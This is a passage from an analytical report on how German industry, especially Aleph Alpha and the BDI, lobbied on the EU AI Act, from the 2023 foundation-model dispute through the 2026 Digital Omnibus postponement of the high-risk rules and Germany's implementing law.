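Most published accounts link the three-country paper to lobbying by Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August, the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg. The German transparency group LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the government's position. Jascha Bareis, writing on the legal blog Verfassungsblog in December 2023, also traced the three-country paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral.

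Access on this scale is striking for a start-up, and the match between its request and the government's position makes some influence likely, though it does not prove that the company changed anyone's mind. The economy ministry had its own motives. In an internal memo of April 2023, also cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, officials recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because of the media coverage. Wissing's party, the pro-business Free Democrats, already had reason to favour lighter rules. American companies were also lobbying European leaders. In June, more than 150 executives, including the head of Siemens, had signed an open letter against Parliament's rules (Fortune, 2023).

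Less evidence connects the BDI with the decision. It had made the same argument in public four months before the three-country paper, and given its usual access to ministries, officials plausibly knew the argument well. But the argument was so common by then that its appearance in a government paper is not evidence of where it came from. The November letter probably came too late to shape the text, because three governments are unlikely to have drafted and agreed a joint position in a day. In October their officials had already met technology companies to discuss cooperation on AI, and Habeck had called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention the BDI in its account, but it was investigating start-ups and large technology companies, so the omission is weak evidence about what the federation did in private. The BDI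 most likely reinforced a position that Aleph Alpha had better opportunities to promote.

### The December deal and Germany's approval

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a final session that lasted 37 hours by the count of Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. They rejected self-regulation and kept two tiers, the upper one for models with systemic risk, as judged mainly by the computing power used in training. The result compares with the earlier demands as follows:

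| | Article 28b, June 2023 | BDI, July and September 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Delete, or limit to known risks | Models with systemic risk only |
| Performance, predictability and similar standards | All foundation models | No general duty | Dropped, except cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
| Information for firms building on the model | All foundation models | Limited duty | GPAI models, with an exception for many open-source ones |
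| Summary of training data | Copyrighted material in generative models | Clarify, later delete | All training content, all GPAI models |

The final Act spared most models pre-release risk assessment, as the BDI had wanted, and included the information duty that the BDI had accepted in principle. The BDI lost on the upper tier and on the training summary, which became broader than in Parliament's version.

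It is unclear how the BDI received the deal. Its member Bitkom complained that the rules on generative AI went too far and would burden companies (Bitkom, 2023), but Bitkom represents software and telecoms companies, so its view does not show what machine builders thought. The KI Bundesverband, the AI start-ups' association, welcomed the agreement for the legal certainty it promised (*EU AI Act*, 2023). Aleph Alpha called the requirements for general-purpose models demanding, but Aleph Alpha's Andrulis, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, thought the current version was "fine" after significant improvements at the end.

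The member states still had to approve the deal, and in January 2024 Germany hesitated. Wissing wanted looser rules, and France also had objections. This time part of the German AI industry urged the government to accept. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024) said it was surprised by the hesitation. It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but warned that failing to pass the law might do more damage, because the European elections and the wait for a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

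Wissing dropped his opposition on 30 January. He told reporters that he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized firms but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*. Luca Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in Euractiv that Wissing was isolated in the coalition and that Germany's decision tipped the balance against France. The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Germany's holdout seems to have won little, since a source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). Bloomberg (2024) quoted Wissing as promising to use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when implementing the Act, which was closer to the BDI's main concern than anything about foundation models.

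### The code of practice and the threshold

In the late summer of 2024 Aleph Alpha, the company at the centre of the German debate, stopped competing to build large models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI, as Fortune (2024) reported. Less than a year earlier, the German government had argued for lighter rules, partly to protect the company as a national champion. The Act is unlikely to have been the main cause of the change, because the duties for model developers had not begun to apply and few start-ups anywhere had raised enough money to compete.

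The Act keeps a form of the self-regulation that the three governments had wanted, through a code of practice for GPAI models that became available in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding, so a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. Aleph Alpha told the Commission that it would sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, in keeping with its new business (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*).

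The BDI does not appear to have taken a public position on the code. Its joint paper with MEDEF that September lists access to AI models as an essential condition for AI innovation, along with data, computing infrastructure and skilled people. Access to models mainly concerns companies that use them, which fits a German industry with fewer developers of its own to defend.

In February 2026 the BDI returned to the subject in two sentences at the end of its paper on the Digital Omnibus. It noted that the Commission had not adjusted the threshold of 10^25 computing operations and asked for something more flexible, based on "actual risk not addressed in other regulation rather than arbitrary numbers", but suggested no alternative measure. DIHK had made a fuller case in 2023, saying that many companies considered computing power an inadequate criterion and that a cut-off could encourage developers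 to build weaker models just to stay below it.

Computing power is a crude measure of risk. A small, well-trained model can be more dangerous than a large, clumsy one, and a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 then met the threshold. But a developer can calculate computing power before training ends, while actual risk becomes visible only through testing, which is one of the duties the threshold triggers. If the duty applied only after someone had demonstrated the risk, the developer of an untested model would have little reason to test it. The BDI's phrase "not addressed in other regulation" would narrow the duty further by extending its complaint about double regulation from products to models.

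The Act is also less rigid than the BDI's wording implies. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, with the same ceiling as for breaches of the high-risk rules. The 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk rules and appears to have left the computing threshold unchanged. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, so the BDI could still get a different one without new legislation.

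## The 2025 call to postpone the Act, and the BDI's weight in Berlin and Brussels

In July 2025 the BDI asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules by 24 months. A year later the EU postponed them by 16 months for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for the products covered by Annex I. Some delay would probably have come without the BDI, because the technical standards were late and the Commission had already promised to simplify its digital laws. When the BDI asked for more than the Commission had proposed, it usually failed, with the important exception of the change for machinery.

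### Two more years

The July paper, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025), covers EU digital law from cybersecurity to gigabit networks. In its chapter on AI, the BDI (2025) asked for a 24-month extension for high-risk systems under both annexes. It wanted the same extension for general-purpose AI models, but the duties for their developers began on schedule 18 days later. It also wanted transition periods to depend on when harmonised standards became available. For EU digital laws in general, it suggested postponing or easing duties until 36 months after the standards were ready, perhaps through a "stop-the-clock" mechanism.

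The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, published that November, contained a link of this kind. The duties for Annex III uses would begin six months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were in place. Without such a decision, they would begin in December 2027, and the duties for Annex I products would begin in August 2028.

By February 2026 the BDI wanted a fixed date instead, arguing in its paper on the Omnibus that companies could not plan around a date the Commission could move by its own decision. The Commission's link differed from the one the BDI had wanted in July, which would have guaranteed companies time after the standards arrived. The Commission's version could have started the duties early and at six months' notice.

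The BDI also asked lawmakers to take the new dates out of the Omnibus and pass them separately in a simplified procedure. The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the BDI did not believe Parliament and the Council could agree on the whole package by then. It repeated its demand for 24 months and wanted fines deferred for the same period.

### Thirty-five standards

The BDI called for the delay mainly because companies will depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and typically need at least 12 months to put even one into practice. Companies can work on several at once, so the number of standards matters less than the date of the last one a product needs. A provider of hiring software, for example, cannot settle its procedures for risk management, data quality and logging until it knows what the standards for each require.

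The BDI was right that the standards were late. According to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The BDI and BDA had already asked for a longer transition in July 2023, in *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, so that standards bodies, authorities, testers and companies would have time to prepare.

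Even the new dates are too early under the BDI's 12-month rule. The rule would have required the standards for Annex III systems to be ready by the start of December 2026, and most were not. If lawmakers accept the rule, they will soon face a request for another delay.

But the argument has two weaknesses. First, standards are voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it meets the law, though this is harder and riskier, especially for a small firm. Second, companies send many of the experts who write European standards, so industry partly controls the pace. Starting the duties only some time after the last standard is finished would reward those who delay the work.

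### What the delay costs

The delay leaves people the Act should protect without some of its safeguards for longer. For example, hiring software might mark down applicants with gaps in their CVs, which disadvantages mothers. The provider of a new system would have had to look for such a bias from August 2026, but now has to do so only from December 2027. Laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before she can use them.

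For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. Article 111(2) of the Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules began to apply, until its design changes significantly. Postponing the rules therefore also postpones the cut-off for this exemption. A provider that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. According to recital 39 of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a single unit sold before the cut-off exempts all later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Most software changes often, which limits the problem, but the exemption gives providers a reason to put off design improvements.

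Delay also puts companies that prepared at a disadvantage. A firm that hired specialists and tested its data in time for August 2026 now competes for 16 months with firms that did neither. Its work keeps some value, because the duties will still apply later and customers may ask for evidence of quality. But if the EU postpones the rules again, waiting will have been the better choice twice, and fewer firms will prepare for the next deadline.

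The BDI, by contrast, warned in July 2025 that many companies would postpone investment in high-risk AI if the deadlines stayed, because the legal uncertainty without finished standards was too great. This is plausible, but the BDI gave no figures, and a company unsure what a standard will require in 2028 may hold back investment just as it would have in 2026.

Some critics of the Act were also dissatisfied with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they only gave Brussels more time. Companies will have the same trouble with a badly designed duty in 2027.

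### How the new dates became law

The negotiations broke down at the end of April 2026 over AI in industrial products that sector laws already cover (Glismann and Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute", according to the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

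The whole package passed just in time, although the BDI had thought it could not. The dispute over industrial products, where the BDI and its members were demanding changes, nearly prevented the postponement, so the BDI's request for a separate vote now looks sensible.

The months in this table run from August 2024, when the Act came into force:

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
| --- | --- | --- |
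| Original Act | August 2026 (24 months) | August 2027 (36 months) |
| BDI and BDA, July 2023 | 36 months | 48 months, as an example |
| BDI, July 2025 and February 2026 | August 2028 (48 months) | August 2029 (60 months) |
| Commission's draft, latest dates | December 2027 (40 months) | August 2028 (48 months) |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 (40 months) | 2 August 2028 (48 months) |

Lawmakers thus gave the BDI the fixed dates it wanted. They chose the latest dates in the Commission's draft but did not extend them. Providers of Annex III systems got four months more than the BDI and BDA had wanted in 2023, and product makers got the 48 months that the two had then suggested as a possibility. In recital 40 of the law, lawmakers gave the same reasons for the delay as the BDI: the standards and the national authorities were late, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

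The final rules on marking AI-generated content gave the BDI less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's draft gave providers a six-month grace period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The BDI wanted 12 months, with newer systems and deployers also covered. Lawmakers shortened the period to four months, until 2 December 2026, and kept it limited to the older systems.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment survived

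Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most manufacturers will never have to do one of these assessments.

The BDI had opposed it since 2023, when it and the BDA called the concept unclear and said that other parts of the Act already covered it. In February 2026 it asked lawmakers to delete Article 27. It argued that EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and that in practice the two cover nearly the same concerns. (The BDI described the duty as one for providers, but it belongs to deployers.)

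The two assessments overlap. Someone who assesses a credit scoring system under data protection law will already have described its purpose, its data and many of its risks. But that assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while the one under the Act also has to consider, for instance, who might be harmed by the system's decisions and what they can do about it. Lawmakers kept Article 27 but now let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. The Commission's AI Office must also provide a questionnaire template. These measures address the BDI's complaint about paperwork without removing the protection, and they fit better with its own statement of July 2025 that simplification should not reduce "the rights of natural persons".

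Several other requests failed. The BDI had welcomed the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category on their own assessment, but lawmakers kept the registration and reduced the details providers must enter. They left Annex III unchanged, although the BDI wanted some of the listed uses clarified or removed, and they did not adopt the broader exemption for research and testing that the BDI had drafted. The BDI also wanted the rule about units of the same type and model moved from a recital to the Act's articles, where it would be binding, but lawmakers left it in the recital.

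### What Berlin did with the BDI's papers

Germany's lobby register shows who the BDI sent its papers to. According to the register entry *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (BDI, 2026), the February paper went to members of the Bundestag and to the ministries for labour, digital affairs and the economy on the day it was published. The BDI filed the entry five weeks later, on 30 March. The entry shows that the paper was sent, but not whether anyone read it or changed a position because of it. Spending figures are even less useful here, because lobbyists report their total lobbying spending to the German and EU registers, and the BDI also lobbies on energy, tax and trade.

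At a digital summit in Berlin in November 2025, the German and French governments called for a 12-month postponement, half as long as the BDI had asked for.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which contains Germany's comments on a draft of the Act from September 2022, shows how far Berlin's priorities could differ from the BDI's. On the opening recitals, Germany asked for clearer protection of national data protection rules and reserved its position on biometric identification. It proposed shortening a list of examples of logic-based AI to avoid misunderstandings, but left alone the passage that counts statistical learning techniques as machine learning. The BDI's idea that only systems which keep learning should count as AI does not appear there, but the BDI and BDA did not publish that idea until ten months later.

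The German law that puts the Act into effect allows a closer comparison, because the BDI commented on two successive versions. The digital ministry published a draft on 12 September 2025. The BDI sent the ministry its comments on 10 October, according to its register entry *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025). In March 2026 it sent comments on the government's bill to the Bundestag and the same three ministries.

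In October the BDI asked for companies to be able to discuss new and forthcoming products with the authority in confidence. The government then added a provision to the bill giving the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the task of advising on individual cases, including whether a system is high-risk. The BDI welcomed this as a new feature in its *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2026). The BDI may well have had some influence, since its specific request reached a known recipient and a matching change followed. But this doesn't prove it did, because any company facing a new regulator would naturally want confidential advice, and others could also comment on the draft.

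Most of what the BDI liked in the law was already in the ministry's first draft. That draft put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge, left existing regulators responsible for their sectors and created a special chamber for areas that affect fundamental rights. The BDI accepted the Bundesnetzagentur only as a short-term solution. It wanted a new digital authority under the digital ministry, but the government did not create one. By March the BDI was asking only for a review of how to integrate supervision more closely.

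The BDI had become more demanding on penalties by March, when it called sanctions a secondary task for the authorities. It also repeated its objection to letting the authorities overrule a provider's view that its system is not high-risk. The government kept that power in the bill and could hardly have removed it, since Article 80 of the AI Act gives it to the authorities directly.

The Bundestag voted on the law on 11 June 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt published it on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took up its new role the next day, almost a year after the Act's chapter on authorities began to apply. Germany had thus contributed to one of the two delays the EU gave as its reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The BDI had urged Berlin to pass the law quickly, so it cannot be blamed for Germany's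 part in the delay.

In a resolution on the law, the Bundestag welcomed the aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. This is close to the BDI's language, but other business groups use the same language. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) also called the law good news for companies. The Bundestag listened to groups outside business as well. The evaluation clause in a Bundestag version of the law requires reviewers to consider the views of consumer groups, trade unions and employers, and civil society, as well as whether the law has kept bureaucracy low.

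### Who brought about the delay

The order of events suggests that the BDI does not deserve the main credit. Before it published its July paper, the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline, and the Commission had announced its simplification package, which the BDI welcomed with thanks in the paper. On 3 July 2025, twelve days before the paper, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had published an open letter asking for a two-year pause.

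Late standards are the best explanation for why the EU delayed the rules at all. Even supporters of the Act would have had trouble defending the old date with most standards unfinished. But late standards do not explain the length of the delay, or why lawmakers postponed the rules when the Commission could have written common specifications to fill the gap. The political mood probably mattered more to those choices. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and its simplification drive was partly a response to years of complaints from business, including the BDI's. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate.

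American pressure is another possible cause. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the US government kept criticising EU digital rules throughout the year. This may have made the Commission more willing to give way, but Washington cared mostly about its large technology companies and had little reason to defend European makers of forklifts or lifts. The United States also influenced the debate indirectly, because the BDI cited American deregulation as a reason for Europe to loosen its own rules.

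The BDI is fairly modest about its success. In *AI Act Omnibus*, its article on the May deal, it credited industry as a whole, writing that several changes to the high-risk definition, sector rules and conformity assessment "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". The electronics association ZVEI, for example, had also asked for the merger of the two sections of Annex I. Where the BDI and its members asked for the same thing, nobody outside the negotiations can say which of them made the difference.

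Lawmakers might have adopted the Commission's draft anyway, so one test of the BDI's separate influence is whether they accepted requests that went beyond it. Of the additional requests the BDI made in February 2026, lawmakers did not adopt the 24 months, the separate vote, the end of the impact assessment or the longer grace period for marking. They did adopt the fixed date, but this needed little lobbying because legal certainty appeals to almost everyone. The comparison may understate the BDI's influence, because a lobbyist can ask for 24 months in the hope of getting 12, and no one can observe what lawmakers would have cut from the draft if industry had not lobbied.

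Machinery is where German industry most likely had real influence. The Commission's draft had not moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach, negotiators let the talks collapse over industrial products, and machinery, one of Germany's most important sectors, was then the only one to get the change. But the evidence points to the machine builders and their allies as a group, rather than to the BDI specifically. Lobbying papers and a list of meetings with ministers became public in the case of Aleph Alpha in 2023, but nothing comparable appears to be public about the BDI and the Omnibus.
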